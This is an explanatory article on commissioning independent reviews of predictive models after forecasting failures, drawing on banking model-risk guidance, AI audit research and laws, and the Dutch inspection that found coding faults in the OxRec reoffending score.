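# Independent review of a predictive model after a forecasting failure, and the human checks added to its decisions

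## What counts as a forecasting failure, and who reviews it

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning method that uses data about a case to estimate an unknown or future outcome. Retailers use such models to forecast demand, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, and probation services to estimate who will reoffend. When the estimates turn out to be poor and people have already acted on them, the organisation using the model may order an independent review by people who did not build the model, do not run it and do not gain from its approval. It may also add human checkpoints, where a person must approve, change or reject the model's output before it takes effect.

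Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from banking, where regulators have written down what they expect of anyone who runs a model. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current American text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) sets out five principles for the same purpose. Neither text governs car dealers or probation services, but most of the distinctions also apply to them.

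### From data to outcome

An invented company buys used cars over the internet. A seller types in the car's make, age and mileage. From these data, the predictive model estimates a resale price of €10,000. The company then applies a decision rule, the threshold or formula that turns an estimate into an action. Its rule is to offer 85% of the estimated price, so it offers €8,500, and the seller accepts. The company learns the outcome two months later, when the car resells for €9,300.

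The estimate was €700 too high. Cleaning and repairs cost another €300, so the company had expected to earn €1,200 on the car and earned €500, which is disappointing but harmless. If it had used the same model but offered 95% of the estimate, or €9,500, it would have expected a profit of €200 and lost €500 at the same resale price. The company might have had a good reason for the higher offer, since more sellers accept it, but that offer would have left room for an error of only €200, and the model's errors were larger than that.

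The same is true of models that score people. Suppose a clinic's model gives a patient a 20% chance of missing an appointment. If the clinic's rule is to text a reminder to everyone above 15%, an estimate that is too high does almost no harm. If the rule is to double-book the slot, the same error may leave someone in the waiting room for an hour.

A reviewer who examines the model alone can therefore miss the cause of a loss. The three American agencies exclude simple arithmetic from their definition of a model, so "offer 95% of the estimate" would not count as one. But in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the April letter, they warn that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it.

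### A miss and a failure

A single car that resells for €700 less than estimated is a miss. Even very good models produce misses, and it is hard to tell when they add up to a failure. Bank regulators have set numerical thresholds for this.

A bank that uses its own trading model to decide how much capital to set aside must estimate, for each day, a loss that it should exceed only 1% of the time. A day on which the actual loss is larger is an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a perfectly accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For k = 0 this gives 8.1%, so a supervisor who rejected a model at its first exception would reject 91.9% of accurate models within that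 period.

Raising the cut-off creates the opposite problem. The figures below come from *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors. "Coverage" is the actual share of days on which the loss stays within the estimate.

| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected (99% coverage) | Poor models accepted (98% coverage) | Worse models accepted (97% coverage) |
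|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exception | 91.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No row is good in every column, so the Basel Committee refused to use a single cut-off. Its *Internal models approach* puts a bank with up to four exceptions in 250 days in a green zone, where supervisors generally take no action. Five to nine exceptions put the bank in an amber zone, where the model may or may not be at fault and the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the supervisor raises the requirement further or may forbid the use of the model. The bank must also explain every exception in writing.

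This is useful, but it would suit the car company less well. The formula assumes that misses are independent, but used-car prices tend to fall together, so one bad month can produce hundreds of misses that reflect a single event. The formula also ignores the size of each miss.

So a count of misses is not enough to define a failure. A forecasting failure, as the term is used here, is a run of errors that are larger, more one-sided or more costly than the organisation had accepted. One-sidedness deserves special attention because averages can hide it. Suppose the company buys 1,000 cars under the 95% rule and every estimate is wrong by exactly €700. If half are too high and half too low, the errors cancel and the company still earns its €200,000. If all are too high, it loses €500,000. The typical size of the error is identical in the two cases. (In practice sellers take generous offers more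 readily than stingy ones, so a buyer's errors rarely cancel this neatly.)

A single case is even weaker evidence about a model that outputs probabilities. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of missing her appointment and she misses it, the model was not necessarily wrong. Reviewers need outcomes analysis, which compares the model's past outputs with what later happened. They usually look at calibration and AUC ("area under the curve"). Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of missing their appointments will miss them. AUC is the probability that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who missed an appointment above a randomly chosen one who attended. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.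 For example, a model that gives every patient the clinic's average rate of missed appointments is well calibrated overall but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every probability in an excellent model ruins its calibration without changing its AUC.

Whether a forecast counts as a failure depends on what the organisation had accepted beforehand as much as on the statistics. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies treat persistent deviations outside a bank's "established performance thresholds" as a possible reason to adjust or rebuild a model, so the bank must already have set thresholds. Otherwise, people choose the criteria after seeing the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score used in American criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica compared false-positive rates by race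 and argued that the score discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the score was calibrated across groups. An organisation that has not chosen between such criteria beforehand will find it hard to say whether its model failed.

### Four kinds of examination

People use "review", "validation" and "audit" loosely, often for the same thing. Four activities are worth keeping apart.

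| Activity | Who does it | Question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | The team that runs the model | Are inputs and errors still within the agreed limits? | Regular reports, and an alert when a figure crosses a limit |
| Internal validation | Specialists in the organisation, preferably outside the development team | Does the model perform as expected for its intended use? | A report on errors, limitations and conditions of use |
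| Independent review | People with no part in building or running the model and no gain from its approval | What went wrong, how badly, and why? | Findings and recommendations for whoever ordered the review |
| Audit against a law or standard | Internal auditors, outside auditors or a regulator | Does the organisation comply with a given text? | A judgement of compliance, or a list of breaches |

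Monitoring exists largely to catch drift, a change over time that makes a fitted model less accurate. The data may change, as when the car company expands into a region where people drive older cars. The relation between the data and the outcome may also change. For example, if fuel prices jump and buyers stop wanting large diesels, a large diesel with the same mileage is worth less than before.

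Validation tests whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, before or after deployment. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, it normally happens before first use. The guidance allows earlier use for an urgent business need, in which case the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also lists outcomes analysis and monitoring as components of validation, which is one reason the activities are hard to separate. In practice they differ in who does the work and how broadly they examine the model. A monitoring team checks whether this month's errors look normal, while a validator also checks whether the design made sense.

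An organisation can pass an audit against a standard even if its model's forecasts are terrible. Auditors check whether the organisation does what the standard requires, which may be only that somebody monitors the model and keeps records. According to the American agencies, internal auditors should generally not repeat the validators' work, but judge whether the bank's controls on its models are rigorous and whether staff follow them. Vadlamani and colleagues use "audit" much more broadly. Their functional audits test whether a deployed system still performs reliably, and their operational audits cover the data pipelines and logging around it. Only their compliance audits match the narrow sense in the table. Anyone commissioning an "audit" should ask which kind the supplier will deliver. The Dutch inspection of OxRec, a reoffending score for probation work, shows how important it can be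 to check the running system itself.

Regulators differ in how much they emphasise a reviewer's independence. The British principles, as the National Law Review summarises them, call for independent validation. The American agencies write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure", though they also warn about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. They want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get something changed. A separate department can lack all of these, so the American position is reasonable for routine validation. It looks weaker after a costly failure, because the validators may have approved the model and would be reviewing their own judgement.

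Reviewers from outside an organisation are more independent but have less access to its systems. Vadlamani and colleagues describe internal teams as able to see a system's code, data and training, trusted third parties as having partial access, and outside researchers as usually limited to feeding in inputs and observing outputs. An outside researcher with such limited access could show that the car company's estimates run high but could hardly find out why. An independent review after a failure needs reviewers who have nearly as much access as the internal team but don't share its interests, and usually only the organisation's senior leaders can grant that access.

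### Management and the supervisory board

Management chose the model, set the decision rule and probably reported the early profits, so it has a stake in the outcome of the review. This makes the supervisory board important, because it oversees management without running the organisation.

German law requires the separation. *The Governance System of Germany* (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026) describes a management board that runs the company day to day and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the management board's members, sets their pay and approves major decisions. Nobody may sit on both boards. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, representatives of employees and trade unions hold half the seats on the supervisory board.

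Ireland, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States use a single board. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) describes such boards as bringing together executives, who run the company, and non-executives. The chief executive may therefore be present when the board discusses the chief executive's model, so the non-executive members or a committee of them have to do the supervisory board's work. From here on, "supervisory board" includes them.

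Under either system, the board decides what types and degree of risk the company will accept and oversees how management handles them. For the car company, that includes deciding whether a €200 margin is acceptable when the model's errors run to €700. The OECD also considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent audit committee of the board, which gives the board a source of information besides management. It is less certain that the committee's members can judge that information. Since 2021, German law has required an audit committee to include one member with expertise in accounting and another with expertise in auditing, but neither qualification covers how to read a calibration chart.

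### Where people step in

Staff can correct a model's output in two ways. An override is a person's decision to depart from the output in a single case, as when a buyer at the car company spots rust in a photograph and lowers the offer. An overlay is a manual correction to many outputs at once, usually by management, such as taking 5% off every estimate while the market falls. Overlays are quick, and the American agencies list them among the possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. But an overlay is itself a forecast, made by people whose accuracy may be unknown, so the British principles call for independent review of such adjustments.

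A human checkpoint makes someone responsible for reviewing the model's decisions, and organisations arrange it in one of three ways. Suppose the car company makes 1,000 offers a week.

When every case needs approval, a member of staff confirms each offer before it goes out. At five minutes an offer, this takes about 83 hours a week, the work of two people. The review can still become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. This is likely in someone who has just approved 200 sensible offers.

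When staff review only selected cases, they see the offers that meet some condition, such as those above €20,000 or for rare cars. They can spend half an hour on each, but they miss errors in the offers that aren't selected. If the model overvalues ordinary family cars by 7%, staff won't see the error because those cars don't meet the condition.

Reviewing a sample of offers after they have taken effect is only loosely a checkpoint, but it is included here because the findings can change later offers. A random sample doesn't have the kind of blind spot just described, but it easily misses rare faults. If 2% of offers are badly wrong, a sample of 50 contains none of them about 36% of the time (0.98^50). Random sampling is better at finding a common, one-sided error, provided someone waits for the resale prices and compares them with the offers.

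Companies often combine these. How well each works depends on what people actually do at the screen, and Vadlamani and colleagues concede that auditors have no good benchmarks for judging that.

After a failure, the supervisory board first appoints reviewers, agrees on their questions and secures the records. The reviewers check that the system in operation is the one its designers specified, because otherwise they may spend weeks analysing the wrong model. They then measure the errors and look for the cause. It may lie in the data, the model, the decision rule or several of these together, as some have argued about the American house-buying business Zillow Offers. The board then uses the findings to decide whether to repair, restrict or retire the model. It makes sense to design human checkpoints only after that decision, and to test them before relying on them.

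## Commissioning the review

When a supervisory board hears of a forecasting failure, the model is usually still in use. The used-car company keeps making 1,000 offers a week while the board looks for reviewers, and the company's engineers are probably already trying to fix the fault. The offers may lose money and hasty repairs may destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so the board has to address both risks before it appoints anyone.

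### Limiting losses and keeping evidence

Suppose sellers accept 300 offers a week under the 95% rule, and the estimates are typically €700 too high. The company would lose €500 a car, as worked out earlier, or €900,000 on new purchases during a six-week review. It could stop buying altogether, or go back to offering 85%, which stays profitable at the same resale prices, though fewer sellers would accept. The lower offer changes only the decision rule, so the reviewers can still observe the original model in use.

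The company might also cap its purchases, or exclude the kinds of car on which the model made the largest errors. A model that has already failed warrants at least as much caution as the Federal Reserve guidance recommends for one a bank has not yet validated.

Suspending a model that scores people is harder. A probation officer who no longer has a reoffending score must still advise the court that week, and her unaided judgement may be no better than the score. One compromise is to keep the model running but hide its scores from staff, so that reviewers have new outputs to study and the scores don't affect decisions.

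Freezing a model means keeping an exact copy of the version that made the bad forecasts and recording every later change to the live one. The copy must include the code, the fitted parameters, the training data, the steps that clean the inputs and the settings of the decision rule. The company can test the copy by running a hundred old cases through it. If the results don't match the original estimates, something is missing. Freezing quickly matters most for models that retrain automatically, because the version that priced cars in March may no longer exist in April. If a vendor supplies the model, the company should ask at once for a copy of the old version, since the vendor may update the model for all customers.

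For each case, the company should keep:

- the inputs as they arrived, with the time;
- the model version, the estimate and the offer;
- any override, with the name of the person who made it and the reason;
- any overlay then in force;
- the outcome, or the fact that the seller refused.

The frozen copy should include the inputs as the model received them, which is easy to overlook. If a seller enters 60,000 km and a mechanic corrects the record to 90,000 after the purchase, a reviewer who sees only the corrected record will conclude that the model overvalues cars with high mileage, when it was given a false figure. The company should also suspend automatic deletion of emails and messages about the model, and give the frozen copy to someone outside the team that runs it.

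### Choosing the reviewer

The table compares the usual candidates. Its entries are generalisations, so a particular firm or regulator may be much better or worse than described.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power to compel answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validators | Know the model and the business | Weak if they approved the model | Nearly everything | Only what the board or management gives them |
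| Outside firm | Varies, but may have seen similar failures elsewhere | The organisation pays, and the firm may want more work | Whatever the contract grants | Only through the contract |
| Academics | Strong on methods, weaker on the business | Often no commercial stake, but they may want data or a publication | Often outputs only | None |
| Regulator or inspectorate | Strong on the rules; modelling skill varies | High, unless it promoted the model | Partial or full | Legal powers, within its field |
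| Public audit office | Strong on controls and public spending | High | Wide, but in public bodies | Usually legal powers over public bodies |

A car company can't appoint a regulator to review its model, although a regulator may decide to investigate on its own. A public inspectorate carried out the Dutch examination of OxRec. Most private organisations choose among internal validators, outside firms and academics, and a mixture probably serves them best. The outside firm can lead, an academic can check the methods, and the internal validators can show the others where the data are without having a say in the findings. Such a team can't force employees to talk, so the board has to instruct staff to answer its questions and promise that those who answer honestly won't suffer for it.

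Vadlamani and colleagues add an easily forgotten group, the people who use a system and notice odd results. Sellers surprised by a generous offer, or dealers who learned which cars the company overpaid for, may have known about the fault for months.

### What the American banking guidance asks of a reviewer

The April 2026 banking guidance, SR 26-2, succeeded SR 11-7. It is useful outside banking mainly because it describes the reviewer as well as the review.

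The agencies' "effective challenge" requires expertise, independence and standing, and a review can fail if any of these is missing. Suppose a validator at the car company sees the estimates running high in March. She lacks expertise if she can't distinguish drift from a bad month, independence if her bonus depends on the number of cars bought, and standing if she reports the fault and the purchasing manager carries on until June. Outside reviewers are often weakest on standing because they can deliver a correct report but can't make anyone act on it, so a direct line to the board helps.

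The Federal Reserve guidance divides validation into three parts, and after a failure each one leads to a different question.

1. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design: its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. Was this a sensible way to predict resale prices at all? Where the theory is hard to assess, the agencies accept a comparison with other models instead.
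2. Outcomes analysis measures the errors. How large were they, and in which cars? The agencies also recommend it for models that rest heavily on expert judgement, as a way of testing the experts.
3. Ongoing monitoring should catch drift as it happens. Who should have noticed the failure, and when?

The agencies apply the same principles to vendors' models but acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The bank should still learn how the product works and what data its developers used, and compare its outputs with outcomes. Under Federal Reserve guidance, the bank should also document and justify any changes that tailor the product to its business. These expectations are reasonable, but outcomes alone rarely show why a model failed. A company that wants a vendor's help after a failure should make the contract guarantee that help when it buys the model, because it will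 have little bargaining power later.

Banks do not have to follow the guidance. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this change is deliberate, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as though it were law. The firm also reports a common view that the old text was too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The new text gives banks more room to fit a review to the risk, but validators have less to cite when a manager asks why the bank needs a review at all.

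The guidance covers conventional price and default models, even those that use machine learning. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin issuing the guidance, adds that the agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of these systems.

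### What each level of access reveals

A company's data supplier might stop sending accident histories for many cars. If the company's software treats a blank as "no accidents", it will price damaged cars as if they were undamaged. How much of this a reviewer discovers depends on what the company lets her see.

If the reviewer can see only the model's outputs, she can enter invented cars and compare the estimates with auction prices to show that they are too high. She could even find the fault by entering the same car with the accident field blank, then with "none", then with "one accident". But she has to think of leaving the field blank, and a careful person who fills in every field won't think of it.

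Data and logs make the reviewer's search much easier. She can see that blanks rose from 3% to 40% of cars in one week of March, and that the large errors are concentrated among those cars. With the code and parameters as well, she can find the line that turns a blank into "none", correct it, rerun March's cars and see how much of the €700 disappears. She still needs access to staff and documents to learn that an analyst reported the missing data in April and that a manager postponed the repair.

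Researchers on AI audits classify access slightly differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "black-box" access as access to a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" access as unrestricted access to its internal workings, with degrees of grey-box access between them. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

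They make several arguments against relying on black-box access:

- The possible inputs are too numerous to test, so the auditor's choice of inputs shapes the result.
- An auditor cannot study components separately, for example a filter that changes the outputs after the model has produced them.
- A developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them without curing the fault.
- Common methods of explaining a decision from inputs and outputs often fail to identify what caused it.
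- A finite set of queries can prove that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that none does.

These arguments may not all apply to a car-price model. Casper and colleagues draw most of their examples from systems that process images or text, where the possible inputs are practically endless. A price model with 50 makes, 20 ages, 20 mileage bands, 4 fuels, 3 accident histories and 10 regions has 2.4 million combinations, and a reviewer can try them all if the company allows bulk queries. The white-box techniques they describe, such as using a network's internal values to search for inputs that break it, also matter less for a model this small. But their case for outside-the-box access applies almost unchanged, because a reviewer with all 2.4 million estimates still could not tell what the developers left out of the training data, or why.

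*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* is compatible with *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), although the latter defends black-box access. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries yield concrete evidence about how the particular system behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access. A reviewer who receives only documents and interviews cannot check whether the documents describe the system in use.

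Companies reasonably worry that their code or customer data may leak if auditors get deeper access. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. The auditor can develop her tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company can then run them on the real ones. She can work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can also bind her to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. For most price or risk models, on-site work and a confidentiality agreement should be enough, so a company that cites trade secrets to refuse all access is probably protecting something else.

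### Terms of reference

The terms of reference are the written agreement on what the reviewers will do. They are best settled before anyone sees results, because people can later use any open point to soften the findings. The car company's terms might look like this.

| Point | Possible term | Trouble it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Did the estimates run high, by how much, why, and who knew? | A review of the model alone, when the fault lay in the 95% rule |
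| Period | Cars bought from January to June, including those still unsold | Leaving out slow sellers, which may be the worst purchases |
| Pass marks | Average error within 2% of the resale price, overall and in each price band | Choosing the measure that looks best afterwards |
| Drafts | Board and management receive the draft on the same day and comment in writing | Quiet changes before the board reads it |
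| Publication | Full report to the board, with a summary for the public within 30 days | A dispute once the findings are known |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers advise separately; the factual report stands alone | Losing the report in a court case |
| Payment | A fixed fee, whatever the findings | An incentive to please |

The pass marks deserve the most care. Suppose a bad model has a 30% chance of looking acceptable on any one measure, and a manager can choose among five measures after seeing the results. If the measures are independent, at least one will look acceptable 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Real measures overlap, so the figure would be lower, but the manager would still be tempted to choose the most favourable one. A company that sets its own pass marks in advance can still set lenient ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for examining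 the developers of the most capable AI systems, therefore want auditors to be free to define their own measures. A workable compromise is for the reviewers to propose the pass marks and the board to agree to them before the results are known.

Management should see a draft, because the people who run a system can often spot reviewers' mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. In practice, facts and conclusions can be hard to separate. If a draft says that the accident data were missing from 9 March and that management should have noticed, the second claim is a conclusion, but management will call it a factual error. Written comments, kept with the reviewers' replies, at least leave a record of who asked for which change.

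Legal privilege allows a client to keep certain confidential communications with lawyers out of court, so companies that expect to be sued sometimes commission a review through their lawyers. The rules vary by country, and the protection generally covers the lawyers' communications rather than the underlying logs. A company that wants to keep a report privileged also can't easily show it to customers, regulators or the people the model scored. When the purpose is to learn what happened, it is cleaner to separate the factual review from the legal advice, and to ask a lawyer about doing so before the work starts.

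The terms should also specify which version of the model the findings cover. Brundage and colleagues note that a change to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. If the car company retrains its model in August, a clean report on the July version gives little assurance about the retrained one.

### New laws on outside auditors

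Two American states have recently passed laws that create work for outside AI auditors. Neither law would apply to an ordinary review of a car-price model, but their provisions are worth copying.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first of the three to require an annual independent audit. The audit requirement starts in January 2028 and covers developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but does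 not assess forecasting accuracy.

Under the Act, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor receives all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the methods, the information examined, any material breaches and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

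California has passed a law regulating AI auditors, the text of which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the controls on an AI system that are necessary to comply with state law. The law has no size threshold, so it could cover a modest scoring model if another California law required controls on it. It would not cover a voluntary review after a pricing failure.

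Registered auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Their reports must disclose what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. This last rule meets one of Casper and colleagues' main demands, that readers know how much an auditor could see. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards.

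CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill at the same time, SB 813, which covers how outside organisations may assess AI systems. A California State Assembly analysis from before final passage describes a commission that would write the standards for those assessments. Without such standards, registration shows only that an auditor has filed the paperwork and paid the fee.

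AI laboratories used outside reviewers before these laws, mostly on terms the laboratories set. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave reviewers more access, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which they consider not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, but that gives them little reason to understate what evaluators can already do.

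### Can a paid reviewer be independent?

A firm that depends on the companies it reviews has a reason to go easy on them. It may hope for another contract, or worry that a reputation for harshness will put off other clients. Brundage and colleagues propose four remedies, none of which fully solves the problem.

Disclosing financial relationships lets readers discount a friendly report, but the relationships continue. Standard terms of engagement make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor if most of the market adopts them. Cooling-off periods prevent people from moving straight between auditor and client, but they shrink an already small pool of experts, and legislators tend to weaken them. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from negotiating for or accepting such a job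 while they are taking part in the audit.

The remaining remedy is for an industry fund or a regulator to pay the reviewer and, preferably, to choose the reviewer as well. This would address the reviewer's dependence on the developer directly, but somebody has to run the fund, and Brundage and colleagues say only that such arrangements need urgent exploration. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result is easier to enforce but does much less, because an auditor on a fixed fee can still hope that the developer will hire the same firm next year. The Illinois audits start in 2028 and the Californian register in 2029, so there is no record yet of whether either set of rules produces tougher findings.

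A single company can make its review more independent without waiting for a fund. Its supervisory board can choose the reviewer and pay from its own budget, so that the managers under review cannot control the fee. The board can also promise the full fee even if the work ends early, and bar the reviewing firm from selling the repairs it recommends. The firm may still want to please the board, which approved the model's budget and, like the managers, would prefer a mild report. Publishing the report helps, because other specialists can then criticize a weak analysis. Using internal validators or unpaid academics instead would not solve the problem, since the validators depend on the company for their salaries and the academics may depend on it for data.

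## Checking the running system against its specification, as the Dutch probation inspection did

The software an organisation runs may differ from the model its designers specified. A programmer may have copied a number wrongly, or staff may understand a question differently from the people who wrote it. Reviewers who measure the errors before checking for this can blame a sound model for a typing mistake. They should begin by comparing the code with the specification. They should also check that staff define the inputs as the developers did, and that the organisation scores the kind of people or cases the developers built the model for.

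The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate made all of these checks when it examined the reoffending score OxRec in 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"; Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), concludes that the Dutch probation services had never applied the tool correctly since introducing it in 2018.

### What OxRec does

Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) presented OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*. They fitted it to the records of 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and tested it on another 10,226. They used Cox regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic speeds up or delays an event, in this case a new offence.

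The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, length of imprisonment, previous violence, employment, income and drug use. It estimates the probability of reoffending within one year and within two years, for any offence ("general reoffending") and for violent offences. A decision rule then turns the two-year probability into a risk category. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%.

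The three probation organisations in the Netherlands together used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. A probation worker gathers information on matters such as housing, debts and addiction, then fills in OxRec and gives her own judgement of the risk. Her report goes to the prosecutor or the court and may recommend conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place. The report includes the OxRec score, and the Inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mention it.

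### How the Inspectorate examined it

The inspection lasted from January to October 2025. The Inspectorate read policy documents, training material and the scientific studies behind the tool. It interviewed directors, IT staff, privacy officers, trainers and five probation workers, and also outside experts, including a law professor who had criticised OxRec in 2020. It also had the source code, the functional design (the specification programmers build from) and the version history (the record of every change to the code).

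A reviewer needs to decide early which document counts as the specification. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues published the formulas for the Dutch version in January 2019, in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*. But the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the government's Algorithm Register gives April 2018 as the start date. The programmers must have worked from an earlier text, and any difference between it and the published one could be a source of error.

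The Inspectorate compared the code with the published studies. It then created a data set of every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation services' software did it. Other reviewers can do the same by rewriting the calculation from the specification, feeding the same inputs to the new version and the running system, and tracing every difference to its cause. If there are too many possible inputs to test, they can use stored cases and add invented ones for rare situations.

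OxRec's formulas were public, and its percentages appeared in probation reports. A defence lawyer who knew the answers her client's probation officer had entered could in principle have recalculated the score and noticed that it was wrong without seeing the code, although she could not have told why.

### Three faults in the code

The Inspectorate found three faults, all of them present since 2018:

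- The software used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners and the non-prisoners' formula for prisoners. This made non-prisoners' risks too high and prisoners' risks too low.
- It treated people who had been in prison for less than six months as non-prisoners.
- For general reoffending, the parameter for drug use was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' risks too low.

For short-term prisoners, the misclassification and the swap cancelled out. The software wrongly labelled them non-prisoners but then, because of the swap, gave them the prisoners' formula. In the Dutch records that Fazel, Wolf and colleagues used, 76% of prisoners had served less than six months, so a programmer who tested the software on a typical prisoner without a drug problem would have got the published answer.

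The cancellation also complicates the repair, because correcting only the swap would give short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time. This risk is a good example of why the Inspectorate recommends verifying the software again after every change.

Thorough testing could have used just six cases: a long-term prisoner, a short-term prisoner and a non-prisoner, each with and without drug use. Someone could have worked out the expected results by hand in an afternoon and run the tests after every change to the code. The three long-established tools that the probation services use for male sex offenders (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) had no such faults in their code, though the software did not calculate the combined score that their manuals require.

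### One score worked by hand

In the formulas that Fazel and colleagues published for the Netherlands, the two-year risk of general reoffending is

risk = 1 − S^exp(m × (T − 0.039))

T is the sum of the parameters for a person's answers. S is the probability that someone for whom the bracket equals zero will not reoffend within two years, and m controls how strongly differences between people affect the result. The 0.039 makes up for a variable missing from the Dutch version. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and m is 0.8604. For non-prisoners, S is 0.5612 and m is 0.7741.

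A hypothetical man has served eight months and uses drugs, and the parameters for his other answers add up to −0.70. With the correct drug parameter, T is −0.70 + 0.571 = −0.129, so the bracket is −0.168. Multiplying by 0.8604 gives −0.145, and exp(−0.145) is 0.865. Since 0.4450^0.865 is 0.496, his risk is 50.4%, just inside the high category. The faults change his result as follows.

| Formula | Drug parameter | Two-year risk | Category |
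|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' (correct) | 0.571 (correct) | 50.4% | High |
| Prisoners' (correct) | 0.512 | 48.6% | Medium |
| Non-prisoners' | 0.571 (correct) | 39.8% | Medium |
| Non-prisoners' | 0.512 | 38.4% | Medium |

The bottom row combines both faults, as the running system did. (The published formula for non-prisoners also leaves out length of imprisonment. The table keeps the sum the same throughout, so the lower two rows are approximate.)

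The wrong drug parameter lowers his risk by less than two percentage points, and with these formulas it can't lower anyone's by more than about two. It changes his category only because he was so close to the threshold. The swap lowers his risk by more than ten points. It can also raise a person's risk. A non-prisoner who doesn't use drugs and whose answers add up to −0.80 should have a risk of 26%, which is low, but the prisoners' formula gives 33%, which is medium.

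### What the 21% refers to

In the Inspectorate's simulation, the running system assigned the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21% of combinations, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, where the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less, the category was wrong in about 6%, too low in 4.2% and too high in 1.7%.

Errors in the underlying percentages were more common, since a score can be wrong and still fall in the right category. For general reoffending, the system underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 points on average, and overestimated it in the rest, by 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average error was about one point in either direction.

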